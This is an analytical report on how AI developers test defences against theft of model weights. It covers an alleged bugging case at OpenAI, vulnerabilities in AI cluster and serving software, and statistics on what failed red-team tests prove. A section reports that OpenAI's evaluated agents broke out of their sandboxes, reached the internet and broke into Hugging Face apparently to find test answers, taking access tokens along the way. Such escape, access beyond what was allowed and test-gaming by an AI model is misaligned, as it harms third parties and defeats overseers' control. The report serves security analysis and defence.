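On 30 September 2026, a counter-surveillance team at OpenAI swept an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a hidden recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television. OpenAI described the device as sophisticated and said it could transfer data in a way meant to evade monitoring, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it around 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

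The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

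Prosecutors allege that in late September Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder and encrypt its recordings. They also say he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. The conference room had no camera when the device was placed there, but Tucker reports that other cameras in the building had recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to enter, almost a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder in another room.

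The argument over bail has been largely about Saudi Arabia, although the charge doesn't mention espionage. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the defendant and that he had a one-way ticket to the country for 12 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They also said that a Saudi military official had booked a flight for the defendant's wife and son after the arrest. The defence replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

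Judge Alex Tse first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't over and said his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to CNBC reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee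 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

By early December, prosecutors were asking a judge to send him back to jail because of his Saudi ties, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports both the prosecutors' position and his lawyer's statement that he has complied with every condition of his release. The trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

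### What the case shows about OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has a team that searches for hidden devices, and it found this one about two days after it was installed. If the team swept each room once a month, a device planted at a random time would have only about a one in 15 chance of being found within two days. So either OpenAI sweeps this room often, something prompted the search, or the team was lucky. OpenAI also traced the device to a suspect within days.

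The alleged recordings make the discovery of the device behind the television within two days look less impressive. If they date from throughout September, many of them predate the device, so somebody made them another way and the sweeps did not stop it. Alfozan may have attended some of those meetings himself, in which case a phone in his pocket would have been enough. We can't infer from one device how quickly OpenAI detects secret recording.

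Access controls on the room were also weak. An employee with no business there allegedly got in to plant the device, and nobody seems to have questioned his earlier visits to the area. OpenAI says that between the discovery and the arrest it suspended his network access, restricted where he could go and placed him on leave. Forlini calls his alleged return on 5 October a continued breakdown in security. But OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI and had just installed a camera, so it may have left the room open to him to catch him.

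The case provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could steal OpenAI's weights, because a microphone can't copy them. OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Nothing in the charge contradicts this, but OpenAI made the statement four days after the arrest, and its reliability depends on the company's logs. The public hears only about devices that somebody finds, and a trained intelligence officer probably wouldn't have left a second recorder in a bag with his identification, so the case is a poor guide to how OpenAI would cope with such an officer.

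OpenAI could learn more by repeating the episode deliberately. It could ask an ordinary employee to hide harmless recorders in several rooms on random dates, without telling the sweeping team. It would then see how many recorders the team found, how many days each took to find, and whether any colleague asked the employee what they were doing.

### Who can agree to a break-in

Physical testers can be jailed even when a client has hired them. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration had the security firm Coalfire test several of its buildings. Two of the firm's employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse after midnight, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed deputies a letter of authorisation, but the sheriff arrested them because the building belonged to the county, which had not agreed to the test or known about it. They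 spent the night in jail on burglary charges. The court administration said it had not anticipated forced entry. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020, and six years later the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle a lawsuit.

AI developers often face the same split between client and owner. A developer may rent a hall in a data centre where another company owns the building and a third employs the guards. It can allow testers to open its own racks, but it can't authorise them to enter through the owner's loading bay. The owner has other tenants to protect and may refuse, or may agree only if the guards know the date, which removes most of the surprise. When the developer rents computing from a cloud company, it may have no right to enter the building and then has to rely on the provider's audit reports, which may describe the locks and procedures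 without recording whether anyone tried to get past them.

A developer could make physical intrusion tests a condition of the lease while it still has other sites to choose from. The owner would order the test and tell every tenant how far the testers got. A senior person at each company would need to know about the test in advance and be reachable at night, and preferably the local police would too. Where the guards are armed, walking through the building with its security staff is a safer but weaker substitute.

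Deception tests also have limits. Testers generally may not impersonate police officers, and in California they need everyone's consent to record a confidential call. They should also ask executives before cloning their voices. Staff may resent an effective test. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent employees a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after complaints. Companies have decent reasons to rule out cruel lures, but a thief would be willing to use them.

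### What AI developers say they test physically

OpenAI has confirmed that it sweeps rooms for hidden devices. Its 2025 announcement of continuous testing by SpecterOps did not mention its buildings.

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its public safety roadmap, saying this matters more as it builds its own data centres and runs more machines directly. If Anthropic owned the building, it could also authorise a test break-in without needing another owner's consent. But the goals are part of a longer list of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of the list by 1 July 2027, so it could meet that target without achieving the data centre goals.

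The same update describes how Anthropic built prototypes of isolated computing environments to find out how much extreme security would slow its work. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not focus on physical controls of the same standard. It plans to start using isolated environments to run models soon. Isolation makes it harder to steal weights over a network, so a thief would have more reason to break into the building or deceive the people who work there.

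## Testing the systems that train and serve models

An isolated environment protects the weights only while they stay inside it. Between the start of training and release to paying customers, the weights pass through half a dozen systems that run different software. Researchers wrote much of that software in the past few years and designed it mainly for speed. Many penetration testers know it less well than they know websites and office networks.

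### Where the weights go

Developers train models on a cluster, a large group of machines fitted with accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns jobs to machines, and a framework such as Ray can spread one program across many of them. Anyone who can submit a job can run code on the cluster, possibly on a machine that holds weights. During training, the accelerators hold the weights in memory in usable form, and the machines constantly exchange results. Verifying every sender takes effort and may slow training, so designers often trust anything already on the internal network.

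The training software saves a checkpoint every few hours, which is a copy of the weights it can restart from after a crash. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours produces 360 checkpoints. If staff delete nine out of ten, 36 remain in shared storage, and researchers may copy some of them for experiments. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

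Staff load checkpoints into an evaluation environment to measure what the model can do. If a test requires the model to write and run programs, those programs run in a sandbox, which should isolate them from the internet and the company's other systems. The model usually runs on separate machines, so a flaw in the sandbox doesn't automatically expose the weights.

Before release, engineers convert the weights into the format the serving software needs, and often compress them so the model costs less to run. Each conversion creates another complete copy. This work may happen on a general-purpose research machine that nobody has listed as storing weights.

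Serving software then loads the weights and answers customers' requests. vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Triton are widely used open-source examples. The machines that run this software are hard to guard because they must hold usable weights while accepting input from strangers. Leading developers may write their own serving software, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of its code comes from other projects. Oligo Security, a firm that looks for flaws in AI software, notes that SGLang's project page lists xAI, the developer of Grok, among its users.

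A partner that sells access to the model through its own cloud may hold another copy, with a different scheduler, container software and administrators. A test of the developer's serving machines does not cover the partner's systems or administrators.

### What the standard methods ask testers to check

The method in NIST's 2008 guide has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In the discovery phase, testers list the machines that respond, identify the software and version on each, and look these up in databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the flaws they found. NIST says most exploited flaws fall into eight categories, including bad settings, faults in the operating system's core, programs that fail to check their input, and incorrect file permissions.

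Two other common guides come from practitioners. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) adds a threat-modelling stage, where testers work out what an attacker would want, and a stage after the break-in, where they judge the value of what they reached. The *Web Security Testing Guide*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, explains how to test a website's logins, permissions and handling of input.

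None of these methods excludes a training cluster. NIST's categories are broad enough to fit most of the flaws that researchers have since found in AI software, and a tester who followed PTES properly would ask where the weights are. In practice, testers can still miss parts of the cluster, mostly during discovery. NIST warns that a scan finds only machines that are switched on and connected at the time, so it can miss the container (a self-contained package of software) for an evaluation, which may exist for only ten minutes. Ray can be hard to spot because researchers often install it as a Python package rather than as a conventional business application, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). A scanner also has no existing record to match against a tool that the developer wrote for its own use.

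The testers' skills also matter. NIST's 2008 guidance asks penetration testers for extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems. That was reasonable at the time, but a tester with only those skills may not recognise a checkpoint or know which service can read it.

| What testers may miss | Why | How a developer could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster schedulers | Running other people's code is their normal job, so a scan may show no fault | Give testers a researcher's right to submit jobs, and ask them to reach another team's checkpoint |
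| Shared accelerators | Ordinary checks stop at the operating system | Put two test accounts on one machine and see whether one can read the other's dummy weights |
| Model files that can run code | They look like data | Send a harmless marked file through every stage and record where its code runs |
| Internal research tools | No public database lists their flaws | Provide the source code and an hour with the person who wrote it |
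| Experiment notebooks, which mix code, notes and results | They belong to individuals and may contain pasted passwords | Search the stored notebooks for working credentials |
| Credentials that machines use with each other | No person types them, so phishing and password tests do not touch them | List every credential that can read weights, its age and the jobs that share it |

Most of the measures in the last column need the developer's cooperation, and several are closer to inspections than attacks. An external team with three weeks and a list of internet addresses could not carry out any of them, and bug bounties often exclude these internal systems.

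### Flaws in the software that handles weights

A container keeps one program apart from the others on the same machine, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to accelerators. In 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the machine it ran on. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warns that a customer of a shared AI cloud could have used the flaw to steal the models of every other customer on the same hardware. Wiz demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published a fix 59 days after receiving the report.

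An external test would probably have missed this flaw, because the vulnerable machine did not have to be reachable from the internet. Internal testers could have found it only if they were allowed to start their own containers and had time to study how the toolkit worked. Wiz advises companies to add a stronger barrier between customers than containers, such as separate virtual machines. A developer can check whether it has added one without hiring anyone.

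Wiz also found a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's serving software. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains how an outsider without an account could start with an error message that revealed too much, then take control of the server and steal its models. NVIDIA fixed the flaws after 81 days. An ordinary tester might well have noticed the error message and reported it as a minor issue. NIST pointed out in 2008 that several low-risk weaknesses can be dangerous in combination and that scanners don't detect this.

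Copied code can put the same flaw into products that look independent. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted network messages in a format that can carry programs as well as data, without checking who had sent them. An attacker who could reach the server could therefore run code on it. Oligo then found almost identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, because developers had copied files from one project to another. The SGLang file named vLLM as its origin. Meta fixed its version in October 2024, and vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular fixed theirs in May and June 2025. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Neither problem had an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, so a scanner could not have matched them to one. A developer that runs two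 serving systems to avoid having one flaw affect both may be less protected than it thinks.

The most important flaw of 2026 for weight theft, also in SGLang, let an outsider copy all of a model's weights from a server whose operator had not set any access keys. It was one of six flaws reported by Apoorv Dayal that CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described on 30 July. CERT/CC had tried without success to coordinate with the project's maintainers, and no fix was available that day, so it advised operators to keep the software away from untrusted networks.

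INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, classes this flaw as missing authentication and rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. The NVIDIA container flaw scored 9.0. The scoring system counts tampering and disruption as well as lost secrets, so a flaw that exposes the entire model but does nothing else scores lower than one that gives an attacker control of a machine. That order may be wrong for an AI developer, and testers who sort their findings by the standard score could put weight theft halfway down the list.

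A routine test would have had a reasonable chance of finding the missing authentication, since trying a service without a password is one of the first things testers do. But the testers would need access to the server's network. Operators are most likely to omit authentication keys on an internal server that only colleagues can reach, which an external test doesn't cover.

Ray runs the jobs that people send it, and by default it did not ask them to log in. This is its best-known weakness, though its maker disputes that it is a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in an open database of flaws, records the maker's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Operators can now turn on a login check, but many ignored the warning about networks. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 230,000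 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo first reported attacks on them, although some were decoys. The intruders mostly mined cryptocurrency and kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, but a thief looking for weights would have had the same access.

In August 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a second Ray flaw. It gave federal agencies three days to fix the software or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Any competent external scan should find a Ray server on the open internet. Testers on the internal network may see Ray running as its maker intends and not report it, even though everyone on that network can run code on the cluster.

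Model files can also carry an attack. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), from the US government's database of flaws, describes how an attacker could publish a malicious model that ran code on vLLM servers under a particular setting. The project fixed this in version 0.22.0. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a similar flaw in SGLang, where the code was hidden in the template that arranges a conversation for the model. Two other tools had already had flaws of the same class. A file format that stores only numbers is therefore not enough, because the accompanying files may contain instructions. Even a developer that serves only its own models may be exposed, because its researchers probably download open models for comparison and may load them on machines that can also read the company's weights.

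Outside researchers found most of these flaws by concentrating on the software, whereas a commissioned team has to cover a whole company in a few weeks. In June 2025, Wiz and NVIDIA knew about both the container flaw and the Triton flaw, but neither had a fix or an entry in the public vulnerability lists. A team that tested a developer's cluster that month by comparing software versions with those lists would have reported the cluster as up to date. A developer could pay for a separate, longer study of the few programs that load its weights, and use the ordinary test to check settings and permissions.

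### The agents that left OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation environment underwent a severe, unplanned test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software through an internal package service, a third-party product that fetched programs from outside and stored them. The agents found flaws in this service and used it to get out of the sandboxes.

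OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at about that time.
- On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders discovered the takeover. They rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
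- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and soon afterwards they were exploiting another unknown flaw in the same product.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. They ran code on its production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity inside its research systems. Agents had taken control of a cluster there and obtained access tokens for the systems that store secrets, manage cloud permissions and build software.

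OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products. The agents were looking for test answers, so the incident is little evidence of how well they would have done if they had been looking for weights. But a thief would want the same tokens, because the permission system controls who can open the storage. How close the agents came to the weights depends on what those tokens allowed.

An external test would not have reached the package service through which the agents got out. A scan from inside would probably have flagged one later step, in which agents exploited a recent, publicly known Linux flaw. Finding the unknown flaws in the package service would have taken skill and luck. But many research jobs shared one credential for that service, and a review of settings could have found this in an afternoon. An assumed-breach test that put testers in a sandbox and told them to reach the internet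 would have led them straight to the package service, since they could reach little else.

In some ways, the incident is stronger evidence than most commissioned tests. The agents kept going for weeks, attacked live systems and ignored every boundary that a contract would have set. They also tested OpenAI's response. Someone looked at the alert of 27 June promptly, but the company took 23 days from that alert to stop the evaluations for good. The incident is weaker evidence about human thieves, who would first have to get into the sandbox.

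OpenAI's subsequent handling of the research model's weights is more directly relevant. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. But another checkpoint from the same family, which was receiving little traffic, stayed in use until 29 July, even though much of the company was working on the emergency. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Any developer could rehearse this by picking a model at random and timing how long its staff take to find and lock every copy.

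OpenAI's other changes mostly limit what a compromised machine can reach. It removed the package service from the research environment and is restricting outbound connections from its research clusters to approved destinations. Untrusted code from models has to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when accessed, and building tools to halt evaluations quickly. If responders can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow research, which helps explain why a developer might not have had them before.

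OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what the agents had done. A fairer test would use an escape that the monitoring team had never seen.

### Guidance written for AI systems

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, it groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, from gathering information to taking data out. ATLAS includes attacks that NIST's guide does not list, such as poisoned training data, malicious model files and copying a model through its answers. It also contains case studies, one of which is cited in GitLab's advisory on the disputed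 Ray flaw. A red team can base a scenario on a case study, and the developer can then say which known attack its testers imitated.

ATLAS catalogues attack techniques but gives no guidance on how many days a test should last, which copies of the weights to include or what counts as a pass. A team could try every relevant technique against one well-guarded serving machine and mark them all as covered without testing the checkpoints. The catalogue also relies largely on attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated, so it can't be complete for software that changes every month. Many of its entries concern a model's behaviour rather than the theft of its weights.

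OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in 2025, is closer to a method because it sets out individual tests. One covers theft of a model during development. Most of the others check how the model and its application behave, such as whether they leak data or obey hidden instructions. A developer that says it followed the guide should therefore state whether its testers ran the theft test, and on which systems.

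OpenAI's incident report suggests a more useful starting point for weights. It recommends that companies write down the security properties that must always hold and have AI agents repeatedly try to break them, because engineers change production systems all the time. For a set of weights, a developer could write at least one such statement for each stage:

- A researcher's job on the training cluster cannot read another team's checkpoints.
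- No credential stored in a notebook can open the weight storage.
- Nothing in an evaluation sandbox can reach the internet, either directly or through another service.
- A model file from outside cannot run code on a machine that can read the company's weights.
- Conversion leaves no copy behind when the job ends.
- A serving machine, including one in a partner's cloud, never sends out weights in response to a request.

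Each statement gives testers a specific claim to disprove, and one success is enough to disprove it. If they fail, the result is easier to interpret than a general report of no critical findings, provided the developer also states where the testers started and how long they tried. Testers should try again after every repair. At OpenAI in early July, blocking one route through the package service left the others open.

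## What it shows when testers fail to reach the weights

Testers may fail to reach the weights because the defences are strong, but also because the testers were weak, the scope was narrow, the time was short or somebody had warned the defenders. If they do reach the weights, they prove that a route existed on that day.

In CISA's 2022 exercise at a large infrastructure operator, the few staff who knew about it asked the team to reach two specialised servers, and the team reached neither. A request for a second login code blocked the team at one server. CISA reports that the team had a plan for the other that looked workable, but the attack phase ended before it could try. By then the team had full control of three workstations connected to the servers, and the operator had not detected it. The operator could have truthfully announced that government testers had failed to reach its most sensitive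 systems, but a reader of the full account would conclude that a thief with another month would probably have reached at least one of them.

### The guards who had seen the plan

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, faced four mock attacks. The site stores enriched uranium and dismantles weapons, and the test was meant to provide realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). OODA Loop (2004) reports that the guards repelled all four attacks, although computer models had predicted that they would not.

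The day before the mock attacks at the Y-12 nuclear plant, two guard supervisors watched computer simulations of them. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the Energy Department's inspector general called the test "tainted and unreliable" and found evidence of cheating over the previous two decades. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes examples guards gave him. They said that in earlier years they had learned beforehand which building and wall the attackers would go for, what the target was, and whether there would be a diversion.

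The surprising result was a reason to suspect a leak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody leaks the plan. The guards have a 5% chance of winning all four fights without a leak and an 80% chance with one. After four wins, the chance that there was a leak is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. These numbers are made up, but the reasoning applies to any developer whose defenders suddenly do much better than their record would suggest.

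A similar effect can occur at an AI developer without anyone cheating. If a manager mentions that this would be a bad month to miss an alert, the defenders will be more careful than usual. The developer can check for this afterwards by comparing how many alerts its analysts opened during the test, and how quickly, with the figures for an ordinary month.

### Whether anyone can test a claim of security

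Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He reasons that security concerns the future, and a prediction with no deadline can be confirmed but never refuted. If somebody predicts that a thief will steal a developer's weights, ten years without a theft do not refute the prediction, because the theft may happen in year eleven. Similarly, Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that someone will guess it.

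Herley mainly criticises people who insist that a particular defence is necessary. Refuting them would require showing that a system without the defence is secure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. The list of supposedly essential defences can therefore grow but not shrink.

A developer that cites a failed red-team exercise is usually claiming that its defences are sufficient. Herley counts this claim as testable because one successful theft would refute it. Each failed attack supports the claim a little, but his argument gives no way to work out how much.

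A developer can still make its claim untestable by wording it vaguely. Herley's example of an elastic condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that an attacker has met it. Similarly, a developer that claims to withstand "sophisticated" thieves could say after a theft that this thief was more sophisticated than it had meant. The developer should specify the attacker, the period and the copies of the weights its claim covers. For example, it could claim that ten criminals with $1 million could not get the weights out of its storage systems within a year.

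*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should be developed. A developer following this advice would publish its claim before the test and narrow or correct it whenever testers succeeded.

One reply to Herley is that a manager deciding how to store a new model needs an estimate of how likely a theft is, not proof, and a failed attack can lower that estimate without bringing it to zero. Herley partly agrees. He considers probabilities very useful in practice, provided that one assumes realistic limits on the attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs. But to know whether a failed attack should lower the estimate, somebody has to judge how likely the testers were to succeed if a route existed, and developers seldom give readers enough information to do that.

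### How far one failure should move the estimate

Let p be the chance, before the test, that a particular kind of attacker could reach the weights. Let d be the chance that the test would have shown this if it were true. Testers can fail because a route exists and they miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no route, which has probability 1 − p. After a failure, the chance that the weights are reachable is the probability of a missed route divided by the total probability of failing:

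p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.6. If d is 0.3, the chance after a failure is 0.42 / 0.82, or about 51%. If d is 0.8, it is 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%. The developer could describe both tests in the same words, even though the weaker one lowers the reader's estimate only slightly.

| Chance before the test | After a failure, if d = 0.3 | After a failure, if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
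| 60% | 51% | 23% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% |

Readers will disagree about p, and most will be guessing. They can still agree on how much the test should change their minds, because a failed test always multiplies the odds by 1 − d. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.05, which is the 51% above. A single failed test would bring a reader from 60% to below 5% only if d were above 96%.

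A reader can estimate d by multiplying two probabilities that are easier to judge. The first, c, is the chance that an open route lies within the test's scope. The second, s, is the chance that the testers succeed on a route that is open and in scope. A narrow scope lowers c, while weak testers, short contracts and forewarned defenders lower s.

If c is 0.4 and s is 0.75, d is 0.3. Better testers would not help much, because even perfect ones, with s at 1, would raise d only to 0.4 and bring the 60% down to 47%. To reach a d of 0.8, the test would need something like 90% coverage and testers who succeed on 89% of the open routes they cover. Some routes are much more likely to be open than others, so coverage is not simply the share of existing routes on the list. A test of three well-guarded entrances out of ten may have a c well below 0.3.

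Splitting d this way assumes the developer has at most one open route. If several are open, the testers have more chances to find one, so d is higher.

Failure also changes where a remaining route is likely to be. In the example with c at 0.4 and s at 0.75, the chance of an open route inside the scope falls from 24% to about 7%, while the chance of one outside it rises from 36% to about 44%. Similarly, people searching the seabed for a sunken ship become more confident that it is in another square when they find nothing in one. If the routes are instead independent, the chance outside the scope does not change. It falls only if good security in one place is a sign of good security elsewhere, which is plausible for two storage systems run by the same team, but much less so for a public website and a research cluster.

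In the 2023 exercise at a federal agency that CISA (2024) describes, the team's failure on one route did not mean that another was secure. The team entered through the outdated web server but at first could not move beyond that part of the network, and it needed the phishing email to reach the main Windows network. If the scope had covered only the web server, the agency would have learned that its internal barrier held, but not that phishing could get around it.

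### Ten failures, or 58 years of them

A developer may repeat the test to strengthen the evidence. Suppose ten teams try independently, each with the same unknown chance q of reaching the weights, and all ten fail. The probability of this is (1 − q)¹⁰, which is less than 5% if q is above about 26%. So the developer can say, at the usual 95% confidence, that each attempt has at most about a 26% chance of success. That is a weak assurance, because a thief with a 26% chance per attempt would have a 78% chance of getting the weights at least once in five independent attempts.

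To bring the limit down to 5% per attempt, the developer would need 59 failures and no successes. For 1% it would need 299.

A somewhat more optimistic estimate comes from treating every value of q as equally likely before testing. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt also fails is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten failures, the next team has a one in twelve chance of success, or about 8%, and ten further teams have a 48% chance of at least one success between them.

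Real attackers do not make separate attempts of fixed length, so it may be better to think in terms of time. If attackers work continuously and have the same small chance of success every day, with a success rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is below 5% only if λ is below about 0.0513. The chance of T years without a success is e^(−λT). Failures over T years rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence only if this chance is 5% or less when λ is 0.0513, so T must be at least 3.00 / 0.0513, or about 58 years.

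To show by testing alone that its yearly risk is below 5%, a developer would therefore need 58 years of failed attacks by people as able as the thief. It could try hiring 58 teams for a year each. If each team matched RAND's standard state operation of 100 people working for a year, the total would be about 300,000 person-weeks. The tests described in earlier sections last weeks or months.

### The same problem in aircraft software

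Engineers of safety-critical software faced this difficulty decades earlier. The usual requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that, with the methods then available, nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate before the software went into use.

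Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer started out knowing almost nothing about its reliability. The observer should put the chance of it running for a further time t without failing at t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, that chance is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of another 1,000. To get even odds of a further billion hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

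By the same formula, a developer whose defences held for three weeks has an even chance of lasting another three weeks against the same team, and about a 5% chance of lasting another year. For a 95% chance of lasting the year, the defences would first have to hold for 19 years. This is less than the 58 years because the two methods estimate slightly different things. Littlewood and Strigini found that such methods generally agree to within a factor of ten. A commissioned test could not run for either length of time.

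The three-week figures are probably too pessimistic, because they assume more ignorance about a developer's security than anyone really has before a test. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that engineers who test a system for only a thousand hours can't conclude it has even odds of lasting a million unless they essentially believed that before they started. A developer that is very confident after testers briefly try and fail to reach the weights got most of that confidence from something other than the test, and should say what it was.

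Littlewood and Strigini list some reasonable sources of prior confidence, such as simple designs, small changes to designs that have already worked well, and mathematical proofs that a design has a certain property. For weights, the equivalent might be that only two systems hold them, neither connects to the internet, and a device outside the thief's control limits how much data can leave. Each of these facts lowers p before any testing. But Littlewood and Strigini also found that past success with a method justifies only modest confidence in its next product, and that combining several kinds of evidence helps less than people expect.

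### Where the assumptions fail

The 58 years depend on a constant rate of success, and there is a little evidence for one. In an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, students broke into a computer system, and the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, according to a 1996 *Conference Report* on computer assurance. A constant rate produces that distribution. If the same pattern held for everyone, a team that stopped after eight hours would fail to break in about 14% of the time. But a system that students breach every four hours has many easy flaws, and the experiment can't show how long experts need to find the last difficult one.

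Testers should succeed less often as a developer repairs the flaws they find, because people tend to run into the easiest flaws first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such a fault hardly changes how often the software fails in normal use.

Unlike ordinary users, thieves look for the unusual combination of events that triggers a rare fault, and once they find it they can trigger it whenever they like. A fault that an ordinary user would encounter once in 5,000 years might take a skilled attacker a week to find. Reliability testers know roughly how people will use an aircraft's software and can select test cases in proportion to that use, but red teams have to guess what a thief will do. In this respect, security is harder to demonstrate by testing than reliability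 is.

The calculation also assumes that the defences stay the same through 58 years of attacks, but a developer will replace its models, clusters and staff many times in that period. Even a repair can make security worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They would start counting evidence from zero after every fix. A developer that repairs something each week would then never have more than a week of evidence, which is too strict if the repair is to a door lock and the evidence concerns a storage server.

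The testers also have to be as capable as the thief. If they use only publicly known methods, the developer will learn little about an attacker with its own zero-days, however many times the testers fail. For routes that depend on a zero-day, s is close to zero, and hiring more such teams does not raise it.

### Why a second team adds less than the first

The ten failures counted as ten pieces of evidence only because the teams were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is hard to achieve even when teams never speak to each other. They were discussing programs that separate teams write for the same task, in the hope that the programs will fail on different inputs. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. In the experiments they cite, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than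 full independence would have. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version.

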